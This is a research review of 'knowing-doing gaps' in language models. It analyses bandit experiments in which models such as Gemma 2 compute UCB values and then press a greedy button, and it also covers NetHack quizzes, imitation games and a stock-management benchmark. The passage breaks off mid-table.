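# Knowing-doing gaps in language models: when trained habits override reasoned plans

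## What a knowing-doing gap is, and how bandit tasks expose one

A language model shows a knowing-doing gap when it has, or even states, the information that identifies the best action but takes a different one. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, played a game with several coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward. Its instructions were to follow a standard rule of calculating a score for every button and then pressing the one with the highest score. The model had pressed only blue and green so far, and it scored them at about 1.17 and 1.47. It gave the buttons it had never pressed a score of infinity, as the rule prescribes, and added in brackets "We'll explore these later". In the next line it named green as the button with the highest score and pressed it.

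The model's arithmetic is inaccurate (the formula it wrote down gives about 1.58 for blue and 1.75 for green), but this doesn't affect the result, since any finite score is lower than infinity. Schmied and colleagues ran the model at temperature zero, a setting at which it always emits its most probable next word fragment, so random sampling doesn't explain the choice. Other researchers had already reported similar mismatches in games in 2024, and later work has looked for them in simulated stock management. Researchers disagree about what sort of failure these mismatches are.

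### From reasoning text to action

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define agents in their course book *Agentic Large Language Models* as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and adapt to the feedback. On their account, a language-model agent consists of the model and a harness, an ordinary computer program that builds the prompts, processes the answers and tracks the state of the task. The harness is necessary because the model retains nothing between calls, so the next prompt must include whatever the agent should remember of its earlier moves. In the button game, the harness writes out the list of past presses and rewards, asks for the next press, carries it out, adds the new reward to the list and calls the model again. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn only through the text it reads.

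Before a model presses a button, it writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes its answer. Van Duijn and colleagues report that when researchers first prompted for such text in 2022, performance on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 16% to 47%. The usual explanation is that a model generates text piece by piece, and each piece becomes input for the next, so later steps can use any intermediate result the model has written down. This makes the opening case odd, because the infinite scores were already in the text the model was continuing when it wrote "green".

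The action is another stretch of that text. Schmied and colleagues instructed the model to end its response with "ACTION=" and the name of a button. A pattern-matching routine then searched the response and took the last match as the move. If it found no valid move, the harness executed a random one. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of six games, instead replaces an invalid move with a default, such as doing nothing, and records the replacement. Neither set-up has a mechanism that ties the move to the reasoning. The harness discards everything except the match, and the reasoning can influence the move only by making some continuations of the text more probable than others. A few logged moves may therefore come from the harness and be no evidence about the model, though in the opening case the response does contain the press of green.

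### The bandit task

The button game is a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for the slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward around an unknown average. Schmied and colleagues took the game from a collection of tasks that Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) wrote in plain language for *EVOLvE*. In another task from the collection, the model plays a fashion assistant that recommends one of five garments and then receives a reward of 0 or 1.

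The agent sees only the reward from the arm it chooses, not what the other arms would have given. Its choices therefore have to serve two purposes, earning reward from the arm that looks best so far (exploitation) and learning about the others (exploration). The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats the bandit as the simplest setting in which these two purposes compete. It shows that a purely greedy strategy, which always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far, fails there. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 60% and 40%, as in the hard version of the tasks by Nie and colleagues, and otherwise give 0. If an agent tries each arm once, there is a 16% chance that the better arm gives 0 and the worse one gives 1. The worse arm's average will then always stay above 0, so a greedy agent never tries the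 better arm again.

Regret measures what such behaviour costs. Nie and colleagues define it, over T rounds, as

REG = E[ Σₜ ( rₜ(a*) − rₜ(aₜ) ) ],

where a* is the arm with the highest true average, aₜ is the arm the agent chose in round t, and E is the expected value. The agent stuck on the worse arm loses 0.2 a round on average, nearly 10 over 50 rounds, and it will go on losing at that rate for as long as it plays. For a good algorithm the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

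Regret alone cannot reveal a knowing-doing gap, because it compares the agent with someone who knows the true averages. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark for stock management, raises the general objection that comparing an agent with a reference player who has privileged information combines "did not know" and "knew but did not act" into one shortfall. To separate the two, the reference player must have exactly the same information as the agent.

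A cruder measure, action coverage, records exploration directly. It is the share of the available arms that the agent has tried at least once by a given step:

Cₜ = (number of arms with Nₜ(a) > 0) / (number of arms),

with Nₜ(a) the number of times the agent has chosen arm a. Coverage that stops rising early is a sign of greed, but high coverage is no proof of skill. An agent that presses ten buttons at random will have touched nearly all of them after 50 steps and will still earn poorly.

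### The UCB rule

The rule that Gemma had to follow is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. It works from the same list of presses and rewards that the agent reads, and so meets the condition of equal information. At step t each arm receives the value

UCBₜ(a) = average reward of a so far + α √( log t / Nₜ(a) ),

and the rule picks the arm with the highest value. The average stands for exploitation. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Since Nₜ(a) sits in the denominator, every press of an arm shrinks that arm's bonus, quickly at first and then more slowly. The log t in the numerator grows with the length of the game, so that the bonus of a neglected arm creeps upwards until the rule returns to it. The constant α sets the weight of exploration: with a small α the rule stays close to the averages.

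This worked example uses a sample prompt from Schmied and colleagues, in which the agent has made five presses: green (0.3), blue (0.1), orange (−0.5), red (0.5) and green again (0.24). With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the values are as follows.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 1.77 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.10 | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| Green | 2 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
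| Orange | 1 | −0.50 | 1.27 | 0.77 |
| Yellow | 0 | none | ∞ | ∞ |

Blue ranks above green, although it has given less reward, because the agent has tried it only once. Yellow ranks first because the agent has never pressed it, so the formula divides by zero and the value counts as infinite by convention. The convention reflects optimism under uncertainty, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook by Slivkins, describes as assuming that each arm is as good as the observations so far allow. With no observations, an arm's assumed value has no upper limit. The textbook's own version of the rule tries each arm once before comparing sums, which produces the same behaviour without infinities.

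Untried arms make the task a convenient probe. While any remain, a player who follows the rule can find the right move by noticing an untried arm, without calculating square roots. Schmied and colleagues call a move greedy if it has the highest UCB value among the arms already tried, and optimal if it has the highest value among all arms. In the table, the greedy move is red and the optimal move is yellow. Once the agent has tried every arm, the two moves are the same, so under these definitions a greedy error can occur only while an arm remains untried.

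"Optimal" here means optimal by the UCB rule, which does not always mean most profitable. With 20 arms and only 50 rounds, trying every arm first uses up much of the game, and Schmied and colleagues found that their two larger models ended with lower regret than UCB in that setting. The researchers attributed this to the short horizon. A UCB test detects a gap between the move a model made and the procedure it was told to follow and had worked through.

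### Three uses of one term

The phrase "knowing-doing gap" is older than language models. In their management book *The knowing-doing gap*, Pfeffer and Sutton (2000) applied it to companies that fail to do what they know they should, and warned executives against treating plans and presentations as substitutes for action. It is unclear whether the machine-learning usage comes from theirs, because Paglieri and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks when they introduced their finding but cited no source for it. The phrase has since come to cover at least three different things.

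The hardest game in the benchmark by Paglieri and colleagues is NetHack, a long dungeon adventure in which a player can end the game at once by walking out of the first level. Models often did this soon after the start, yet when asked in a separate conversation, they correctly answered that leaving means instant death. Their answers show that a direct question can bring the information out, but not that the information played any part during the game, when nobody asked and most of the models only had to output their next move. A model might also answer every part of a problem but fail to put the parts together. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) cites an earlier finding of this kind by Press and colleagues, who called it a compositionality gap. For example, a player may be able to say that rotten food kills and that this piece of food is old, without concluding that it should not eat it.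 Paglieri and colleagues also made a stronger observation. Models died from overeating even when the prompt advised against it, so the relevant fact was at least in the text they were reading.

Schmied and colleagues tested knowledge and action in a single response, where the model computes the values and then, a few lines later, acts against them. Its choice therefore can't be explained by a failure to recall the relevant fact. *PaperGuide* (2026) adapts the probe to three arms with the scores supplied in the prompt, and its results illustrate a practical limit of the method, which reveals little about the gap unless the model reasons correctly fairly often. The reasoning of Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was correct at only 13.7% of the steps, and the model chose the right arm in 41.6% of those. With 64 games of 50 steps each, the second figure rests on about 440 of 3,200 decisions.

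Even here, what counts as knowing is debatable. Schmied and colleagues accept reasoning as correct if the arm to which the model assigns the highest value also has the highest true value. Gemma knew the answer in the opening case by that test, because it had assigned the untried buttons a value of infinity. Yet it also wrote that green had the highest value. A strict reader could argue that the model failed before it acted, when it had to identify the largest number in its own list.

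Van Duijn and colleagues use the term for a different failure, in which a model can write out a correct algorithm, even as working Python code, but cannot execute it correctly. It makes errors as the values of variables change. They attribute this to the design of the models, which work by a form of associative memory and were never meant to track values step by step. People who can explain long division, they point out, also make mistakes when they divide 12345 by 42. They credit Paglieri and colleagues with the observation, although the NetHack cases concern known dangers and involve no algorithm.

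These failures also call for different remedies. For a model that cannot carry out its own algorithm, van Duijn and colleagues recommend handing the code to an interpreter, which will run it without error. This would have helped Gemma little if the model still made the final choice, because it already had the infinite scores that an interpreter would have returned. A player that never thinks of what it knows about rotten food may need only a reminder, but a reminder did not stop the players that overate. *STOCKTAKE* similarly separates failures to work out the state of the world from failures to act on it, and assigns them different remedies. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* finds several sources within the gap, including failures to combine facts, distraction by irrelevant cues, and a poor choice of the next sub-goal. A single percentage reported as a "knowing-doing gap" may therefore combine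 several kinds of failure, in proportions that may vary from model to model.

### A changed ranking, a slip, or no ranking at all

Suppose a man says at breakfast that he will have the salad at lunch, then orders the burger. He may have come to want the burger more once it was in front of him. He may have wanted the salad all along and pointed to the wrong line on the menu. Or he may never have preferred the salad and said so only because it seemed the right thing to say. Only the first case is what economists call temptation, where a person ranks the options one way beforehand and another way when choosing. An observer who knows only what he said and what he ate cannot tell which of the three happened.

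Gemma's response is consistent with all three possibilities. Its line naming green as the highest reads like a simple slip. The model may have written the infinity sign only because that symbol usually follows a zero count in written explanations of UCB, in which case the sign didn't reflect a ranking. The model did explain its choice in a way that suggests a changed ranking, saying green's value was "high enough to warrant another try", but it wrote this after the press, so the sentence cannot have led to the choice. Its remark about exploring the other buttons later is stronger evidence, because the model wrote it before naming green.

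## The bandit experiment that measured the gap

Two studies in 2024 showed that language models explore too little in bandit tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a game with five buttons. One button paid a reward of 1 with a probability of 60%, and the others with 40%. Some prompts hinted at the need to explore, some summarized past presses as each button's count and average instead of listing them, and some let the model reason before it answered. Among the combinations of model and prompt tested, only GPT-4 with all three aids explored reliably. With the hint and the reasoning but no summary, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game in 12% of 40 runs, compared with 3% with the summary.

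With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped pressing the best button in more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 rounds long. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure, and more rounds do not fix it. A few combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often until the end.

Nie and colleagues then computed both terms of the UCB value for every arm, the average and the bonus, and put them in the prompt, so the model only had to add two numbers for each arm and pick the largest sum. They compared every method with every other and counted a win for a method when its reward was significantly higher. Gemini 1.5 Pro won 59.6% of its comparisons with this help and 45.5% with the raw history, while the UCB algorithm won 90.6%. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, given the same two terms, had chosen the best arm in only 16.8% of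 its rounds by round 1,000, against 65.0% for UCB. Difficulty with square roots and logarithms therefore cannot explain the whole shortfall. Both studies scored choices and rewards, and neither checked whether a model had worked out the right move before it made the wrong one.

### How soon the models stop trying new buttons

Schmied and colleagues investigated why models do badly at such tasks. Their paper first appeared in April 2025 with results for Gemma 2 only, and they added two other model families in the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They began with action coverage. Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters each played 64 button games of 50 steps. Their instructions were to maximise the total reward and to think briefly before answering, with no request to use the UCB rule.

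With ten buttons and chain of thought, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons and the two larger models tried 65%. Without chain of thought, all three tried only about 25%, or two or three buttons. With twenty buttons, the larger models reached 45% even with reasoning. The share of buttons tried rose for about the first ten steps and then stayed flat. The 27-billion-parameter model typically tried six or seven of ten buttons and spent the other 40 steps choosing among them. Schmied and colleagues doubled the game to 100 steps for the smallest and largest models to check whether it had ended too early, but the share stayed flat in the second half too.

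The harness contributed little to this. For most models, it replaced an invalid answer with a random press in about 2% of steps, or one press a game. This was often the opening press, when the model had no history to read and answered "random". The rate was zero for the 27-billion-parameter model with reasoning.

Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 levelled off in the same way. In the game with twenty buttons, the best Llama model tried 65% of them and the best Qwen model tried 35%. Larger models mostly explored more, but with ten buttons, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters tried about ten percentage points more of them than the one with 14 billion.

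When Schmied and colleagues replaced the coloured buttons with numbered arms, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's coverage rose from 65% to almost 90% with ten arms, and from 45% to 60% with twenty. They describe this as the same trend, since the model still did not try every arm. But with ten arms the new labels removed about two thirds of the shortfall, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed reluctance to explore. Numbers may make it easier for the model to see which arm is missing from the history, or to produce the next one in order, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

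Low coverage also doesn't prove a knowing-doing gap. A model that was never told to try every button may not have thought the untried ones were worth trying, and then its actions would match its reasoning. To find a gap, the researchers first had to get the model to work out the right move.

### How the test scored knowing and doing

At every step of this test, Schmied and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 27B to write down the UCB algorithm, compute a value for every button, and choose an action based on those values. The model again played 64 games of 50 steps, or 3,200 decisions. They raised the limit on each response from 256 tokens (word fragments) to 2,048 so that the calculation would fit. They used only the largest model because the two smaller ones had trouble computing the values and marking them off in the required format.

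The model had to enclose its values between two tags. A program extracted them and compared them with the true values, which it recomputed from the same history. To count as "knowing", the model only had to rank the right button first, since it often gets logarithms and square roots slightly wrong. To measure "doing", the researchers sorted each press into one of three classes. One of their examples, with five buttons, shows how the classes work. It comes from training text they generated with a UCB program, and it simplifies the bonus to √(1/N), where N is the number of presses.

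| Button | Presses | Average reward | UCB value | Class of the next press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 | greedy |
| Red | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 | other |
| Blue | 1 | −1.91 | −0.91 | other |
| Yellow | 0 | none | counts as infinite | optimal |
| Orange | 0 | none | counts as infinite | optimal, tied with yellow |

The program presses yellow instead of green, the greedy choice. After seven more presses, every button has been tried at least once. Yellow gave −1.03 and orange −1.20, so exploring them turned out to lose reward, though it was correct by the rule. Green's average has dropped to 0.54 over four presses, and red now has both the highest average, 1.13, and the highest UCB value, 1.71. The greedy and optimal moves are therefore the same, and the scoring counts pressing red as optimal.

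At most points in a game, several untried buttons tie for the highest value, as yellow and orange do. Schmied and colleagues do not explain how the program handled these ties. If it accepted only one of the tied buttons, it would have classified a press of any other as "other", even though the rule allows it.

In preliminary runs, Schmied and colleagues also tried to reduce the model's greedy choices through prompting. They used strong language, told the model explicitly to prioritise untried buttons, and said that a button with an infinite value is strictly better than the rest and should always come first. With these instructions the model hardly needs the calculation, since it can comply by pressing any colour missing from the history. The researchers report that the results "remained similar", so the model probably had not merely misunderstood the convention about infinity. They give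 no figures for these runs, however, so the stronger prompts may have helped somewhat.

### Reading the matrix

The resulting table shows how often each combination of the two scores occurred, as a percentage of all steps. The last column gives the row totals.

| Reasoning | Greedy press | Optimal press | Other press | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

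The six entries add up to 100 apart from rounding, so 58.1% is the share of all steps at which the model reasoned correctly and then pressed the greedy button. The share among the correctly reasoned steps is 58.1 divided by 90.3, or 64%. Schmied and colleagues give 64% in their introduction, but their results section presents 58% as if it were the same quantity. By the same division, the model pressed the optimal button at 24% of the correctly reasoned steps and some other button at 12%.

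The paper's figures for the share of correct reasoning are also inconsistent. The results section gives 87% and describes it as the sum of the top row, but that row adds up to 90.3%, and the appendix gives 89%. Rounding could not produce these differences, and neither version of the paper explains them. They have little effect on the conclusion, since dividing by 87 instead of 90.3 would give a greedy share of 67%.

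The bottom row has a higher share of greedy presses, 73%, but they are no evidence of a gap, because an agent that always acted on its faulty reasoning would produce the same row. For example, if the model wrongly gives the untried buttons a value of zero, the button with the highest value will be one it has already tried, and following its own calculation will lead to a greedy press.

The high rate of correct reasoning is also less impressive than it looks. Greedy presses can occur only while some button is untried, so at least 65% of all steps in the matrix (58.1 plus 7.2) took place while a button was untried. At those steps the model could pass the test of knowledge by giving untried buttons an infinite value, even if it computed the other values badly. This is the relevant part of the rule, but applying it is much easier than doing the whole calculation correctly.

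### What a greedy step is evidence of

A greedy press doesn't try a new button, so the player faces the same choice at the next step. A player who tried five of the ten buttons in the first five steps and then only repeated the best of them would be scored as making 45 greedy presses out of 50. A player who made five greedy presses early on, but went on to try all ten buttons and then follow the rule, would be scored as making only five. The percentage of greedy steps therefore depends heavily on how early a player stops exploring, and a single lasting refusal to try new buttons can account for most of a game.

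In the sample response that Schmied and colleagues print, Gemma gave the untried buttons infinite scores and pressed green. This was the twelfth step of a game, and the repetition was already under way. The prompt lists the eleven earlier presses, four of blue and seven of green. Nine of them repeated a button while others were still untried.

Recomputing the UCB values from the history shows that eight of the nine repeated presses went to whichever tried button had the highest value at the time. At one point the model switched from blue, which averaged 0.49 after four presses, to green, which averaged 0.37 after two. A player chasing the highest average would have stayed with blue, but the UCB rule, applied to these two buttons alone, would also have switched. Assuming that the history records the model's own play, Gemma seems to have weighed uncertainty between blue and green and left the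 other buttons out of the comparison. One game cannot establish a pattern, but it does show that "greedy", as this experiment defines it, covers behaviour other than choosing the option with the highest average reward so far.

Two very different kinds of player could also produce these percentages. The model would have an overall greedy share of 65% if it stopped exploring partway through every game, with about 33 greedy presses in each, or if it explored fully in 22 of the 64 games and hardly at all in the other 42. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a split similar to the second case in GPT-4, which pressed the best button nearly always in some runs and nearly never in others. A split that sharp across 64 games would give the overall greedy share a margin of error of about twelve percentage points, but the margins printed with the matrix are two points or less. Results for each game would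 settle this, but the paper reports only the totals.

The repeated greedy presses still provide some evidence, because the harness calls the model afresh at every step, and each time the model recalculates the values and has another chance to correct the omission. Someone who forgot a button through carelessness should notice it within a few rounds. But the successive prompts are nearly identical, so the imagined player's 45 greedy presses are far from 45 independent observations. The growing run of green presses in the history may also make another one more likely, since some models tend to copy actions that are frequent in the text before them.

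The scoring also understates the gap in another way. The 21.6% of steps with correct reasoning and an optimal press include late steps where the model had already tried every button and the greedy and optimal moves were the same. Those steps should not count as successes in resisting a greedy choice. If they made up half of the 21.6%, excluding them would raise the greedy share among correctly reasoned steps from 64% to 73%. Given the matrix, the greedy share is therefore at least 64% among the steps where the gap could appear.

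The "other" presses are a mixture. Some may be exploratory presses that lost out in a tie, as described above. Others may be greedy in the everyday sense. Once every button has been tried, a player who ignores the bonus and always picks the button with the highest average makes presses that are scored as neither greedy nor optimal. Even if all of the "other" presses were exploratory, the model explored or otherwise followed the rule after at most 36% of its correct calculations.

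Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn more generally against judging exploration from single choices. They gave models and standard algorithms ready-made histories of 30 rounds and recorded the next choice. UCB picked the least-tried arm in 46% of cases when the history came from random play, but in only 9% when it came from UCB's own play. In full games, UCB chose the arm with the best average in 76% of rounds, compared with 52% for GPT-4 with the plainest prompt, although GPT-4 was the one that often stopped choosing the best arm. The matrix avoids part of this problem because it counts a press as greedy only if the UCB rule would have chosen differently, so a program that followed the rule would have no presses counted as greedy.

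After calculating the values, Gemma wrote that green had the highest value, and then pressed green. The program that scored the experiment compared the press with the calculated values and ignored this written conclusion. The 58.1% may therefore include two different failures. In one, the model draws a false conclusion from its own numbers and acts on it. In the other, it names an untried button as the best and presses something else. Only in the second does the model act against its own conclusion. Schmied and colleagues do not report how often each occurred, and their one printed example is of the first kind.

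### Whether the rule is a fair standard

Schmied and colleagues use UCB as the upper bound on performance. That is reasonable over long games, but not in the 50-step game with twenty buttons, where their two larger models beat it.

A rough calculation shows why. The researchers drew each button's true average from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in the medium setting they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every reward. The best of twenty buttons has an expected true average of about 1.87, while an untried button's is 0, so trying all twenty adds about 37 to the agent's regret. If the agent then stays with the button that gave the highest single reward, it can expect a true average of about 1.32, and its remaining 30 presses add another 16. An agent that tries only nine buttons, as many as the larger Gemma models tried, accumulates 17 in regret during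 the trials and about 34 afterwards.

| Game | Buttons tried | Regret while trying | Regret afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 buttons | all 20 | 37 | 16 | about 54 |
| 20 buttons | 9 | 17 | 34 | about 50 |
| 10 buttons | all 10 | 15 | 18 | about 33 |
| 10 buttons | 6 or 7 | 10 | 27 | about 37 |

Both of these imaginary agents are cruder than UCB, which keeps comparing buttons after the first round of trials. But the table makes it plausible that leaving half the buttons untried is a good strategy in the larger game and a mistake in the smaller one. Schmied and colleagues do not state how many buttons the UCB test used, so it is unclear which case applies to the matrix.

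GPT-4's results also depended on the length of the game. After 100 rounds with the plainest prompt, its median reward was higher than UCB's, 0.63 against 0.55 on a scale where 0 means always pressing a poor button and 1 means always pressing the best. But in five of the ten runs, it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. The one combination that explored reliably had a median of 0.47. The plain version fell far behind only in games of 500 rounds. Ten runs is a small sample, and a median doesn't show how badly the worst runs went, but a habit that leads to poor results over a long game clearly can score well in a short one.

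Gemma failed to carry out an instruction, whether or not the instruction was wise, but the matrix supports a narrower claim than its usual summary. The experiment does not show that the model gave up a larger reward for a smaller one, because nobody compared the greedy presses with what exploring would have earned in the remaining steps. The standard game prompt also includes the goal of maximising total reward over the 50 steps, so a shrewd player could have had a reason to skip some buttons. Gemma's sample response contains no such argument, nor any reasoning about how many steps are left.

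Results from forced exploration indirectly support the view that the greedy presses hurt performance in the ten-button game. When Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button once before choosing freely, regret fell considerably for all three sizes of Gemma, and the largest came close to UCB. The largest model chose well once it had the information, so its main weakness in that game was in gathering it.

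### Exploration in newer models

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and its largest version is much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Schmied and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to larger models but called for research on those models. Later studies, which restricted the models' reasoning or did not record it, mostly confirm that models explore too little.

Several of them concern older or smaller models. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested how the phrasing of the prompt affects play in bandits with two to five arms. Models not directly told to explore often settled early on an inferior arm, which is consistent with GPT-4 benefiting from a hint. *TextBandit* (2025) removed chain of thought and found that small open models tended to stick with an option they happened to choose at the start. The share of rounds in which they picked the best arm ranged from 25.4%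 for Phi-2 to 89.2% for Qwen3-4B. The share for the larger Qwen3-8B was only 37.5%, so size did not reliably predict performance here either. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes greedy play as the default of most models, but it cites Krishnamurthy and colleagues and Schmied and colleagues for this, so the statement adds no independent evidence.

*Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave the arms meaningful names and compared Gemini, which had no limit on its reasoning, with open models limited to 150 tokens of reasoning. Models with 8 billion parameters explored too little, and the main comparison used larger ones instead. The 150-token limit makes this a weak test of what reasoning can do, since Gemma was allowed more than thirteen times as many tokens when it computed its UCB values.

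The most recent systems appear in *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), which examines how models allocate noisy measurements before making a final pick. It divides the loss into a part due to exploration and a part due to the final selection. In the following four cases, the average final pick scored between 7.67 and 7.76, and the two parts together account for the gap between that average and the best possible score of about 8.76.

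| Model | Reasoning setting | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | off | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | minimal | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | minimal | 0.70 | 0.38 |

All four models lost more through exploration than through selection, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out in September 2026. Gemma showed a similar pattern, choosing well among buttons it had been made to try. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest exploration loss of the four and was the only one that typically produced any reasoning, with a median of 240 tokens a call. The models differ in many other respects, so the reasoning may not explain the smaller loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro then lost most of its advantage in the final selection.

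These results make it likely that models newer than those of 2024 still explore weakly, at least when they answer with little or no deliberation. They do not establish that a frontier model with reasoning switched on will work out the right arm and then press another. None of the five studies tested this directly. A direct test would give such a model the UCB prompt, separately record the values it calculates, the conclusion it states and the arm it presses, and score only the steps at which an untried arm remains.

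## The gap in games, stock management and tool use

Unlike the bandit task, most tasks have no formula for the right move, so researchers need another way to establish what a model knows. They have used quiz questions, the model's general competence, the reasons it writes beside each decision, and classifiers applied to its internal activity. Only some of these methods capture what the model knew or had concluded when it acted.

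### Known dangers in NetHack

Paglieri and colleagues gave seven models a five-question quiz on NetHack. They asked about the consequences of eating rotten food, eating too much and climbing the stairs on the first level, and whether it is a good idea to make a monster invisible or pray to an angry god. They graded each answer by hand for factual accuracy and for whether the model recognised that a player should avoid the action. They also graded whether the same model avoided the action in its own games.

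The grades support the researchers' reported gap for rotten food, but much more weakly for leaving the dungeon. The counts below come from those grades, and the last column includes answers that earned partial credit.

| Action | Models that faced the situation | Models that did not avoid it | Of these, models with the right conclusion in the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 5 | 5 |
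| Eating too much | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Leaving by the first-level stairs | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Making a monster invisible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Praying to an angry god | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Six models left the dungeon, but only two of them, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, had recognised the danger in the quiz. Both models that overate had answered the quiz question about overeating wrong, so the only reason to think they knew better is the advice in their prompt. In nine of the fifteen failures overall, the model had reached the right conclusion when asked.

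A model could also have scored full marks on the quiz by advising caution about everything, because the right conclusion was "avoid it" for all five questions. The grades don't show how often a model made each mistake.

The models took the quiz outside the games, and nothing during play prompted them to recall these facts. The instructions described the "up" command only as going up a staircase and told the player to get as far as possible.

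The benchmark's scores can't show whether newer models still make these mistakes. The NetHack score depends on the highest dungeon level and experience level a model reaches, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, so a newer model could score higher by fighting better while still eating rotten food. The best NetHack result in 2024 was 1.57% progress, by OpenAI's o1-preview, and seven of the thirteen models tested scored zero.

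### Games learned from examples

In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) reported a similar gap but did not test the models' knowledge. They noted that leading models can discuss chess like experts yet play it badly, and linked this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea of know-how. To see whether examples would turn the knowledge into skill, they gave eight models up to 512 recorded episodes of expert play and had them play new episodes.

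In tic-tac-toe, the opponent picked an empty square at random. Games began from partly filled boards, so even a perfect player would win only 85% of them and draw the rest. With the board written out as text, the three o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, matched the expert. The other models struggled to do better than random play. They made few illegal moves, so their poor results came mostly from bad legal moves.

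Ruoss and colleagues tested the models at chess against the engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, and weakened it further by letting it examine only one position per move. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In tests with one example game, GPT-4o had the best average score, −0.63. When it reasoned before each move, with all other conditions the same, its average fell to −0.97.

Most of these models could find the relevant part of a long prompt, since all except o1-mini did well when they only had to copy the moves of a recorded game. But a player can know a lot about chess without knowing the best move in a given position, so the chess losses may just reflect a lack of skill.

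Tic-tac-toe is a better candidate for a knowing-doing gap, because what most people know about it is nearly enough to play it well. But the prompt did not explain the rules. The model was told to infer a policy from the examples and reproduce it, and the harness discarded any reasoning text. A model may have played badly because it was imitating the examples without applying what it knew about the game.

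### A fair oracle for stock management

*STOCKTAKE* records the model's reasoning closer to the moment of action, because the model has to explain every decision as it makes it. The model manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Customers normally want about 20 units a week, and each missed sale costs $20. Sea freight costs from $4 a unit and takes at least three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the next week. Every unit in storage or at sea costs $1 a week. A manager who notices a problem early can therefore deal with it cheaply.

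Six conditions that change during the game are not directly visible to the model: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight rates, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Average demand can rise to 26 units a week during a four-week promotion or to 30 during a seasonal increase of up to eight weeks, or fall to 14 in a lasting decline. The model receives only a noisy sales figure and a noisier forecast. In their first week, a promotion and a seasonal increase produce the same kind of reading, although they call for different orders.

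A program fixes all these changes before the game starts, and the model's orders do not affect them, so different players can face the same events. One player is an oracle, a reference program whose costs are the standard for judging the model's. Some earlier benchmarks, such as the simulated supermarket RetailBench, gave their oracle data that the model never sees.

A small example, using the prices above and ignoring other costs, shows the problem with this. Suppose ten sales depend on a shipment that may get stuck at the canal. Flying in ten units costs $150, and missing the sales costs $200. If the model flies in nothing and the canal turns out to have closed, it loses $200. An oracle that knew about the closure would have paid $150, so the model's shortfall is $50.

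| What the model's readings implied | Expected loss from waiting | Best decision on that evidence | Shortfall against a privileged oracle | Shortfall against a fair oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of closure | $20 | wait | $50 | $0 |
| 95% chance of closure | $190 | pay $150 for air freight | $50 | $50 |

If the chance of closure was 10%, the model was right to wait and was just unlucky, but if it was 95%, the model should have paid. The shortfall against the privileged oracle is the same in both cases, whereas a comparison with a fair oracle, which has only the model's readings, distinguishes them.

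The fair oracle in *STOCKTAKE* keeps a probability for every possible state of the six conditions and updates it each week by Bayes' rule. It then samples about 200 possible futures, works out the cost of a small set of decisions in each, and chooses the cheapest decision. The researchers disclose that the oracle still has one advantage over the models, which is that it knows the true probabilities of each change, while the models get only a verbal description.

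Even a perfectly fair oracle could not isolate the knowing-doing gap. In the 95% case, the model may have understood the danger and done nothing, or it may have mistaken the closure for a false alarm. The oracle's costs are the same either way, so the researchers need the model's written reasons to tell which happened.

### How the four models scored

The skill score compares a model's total cost with two others on the same events:

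skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of oracle).

Each week, the simple rule orders enough to bring the total units in stock and on order up to about 93, regardless of any warning signs. A model's skill is 0 if its costs equal the rule's and 1 if they equal the oracle's. In one scenario, the rule cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude saved $562 compared with the rule and the oracle saved $2,169, so Claude's skill was 0.26.

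The other two measures use the written reasons. A second language model reads each week's reasons and lists which of the six conditions they describe as current problems. Detection lag is the number of weeks between the start of a problem and its first mention in the reasons. The knowing-doing rate is the share of weeks with a correctly named problem in which the importer still ran out of stock.

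The researchers ran four models on 50 scenarios each in July 2026. Each model faced 283 separate problems.

| Model | Problems named | Mean lag (weeks) | Mean skill | Ran out of stock, problem named | Ran out of stock, problem not named |
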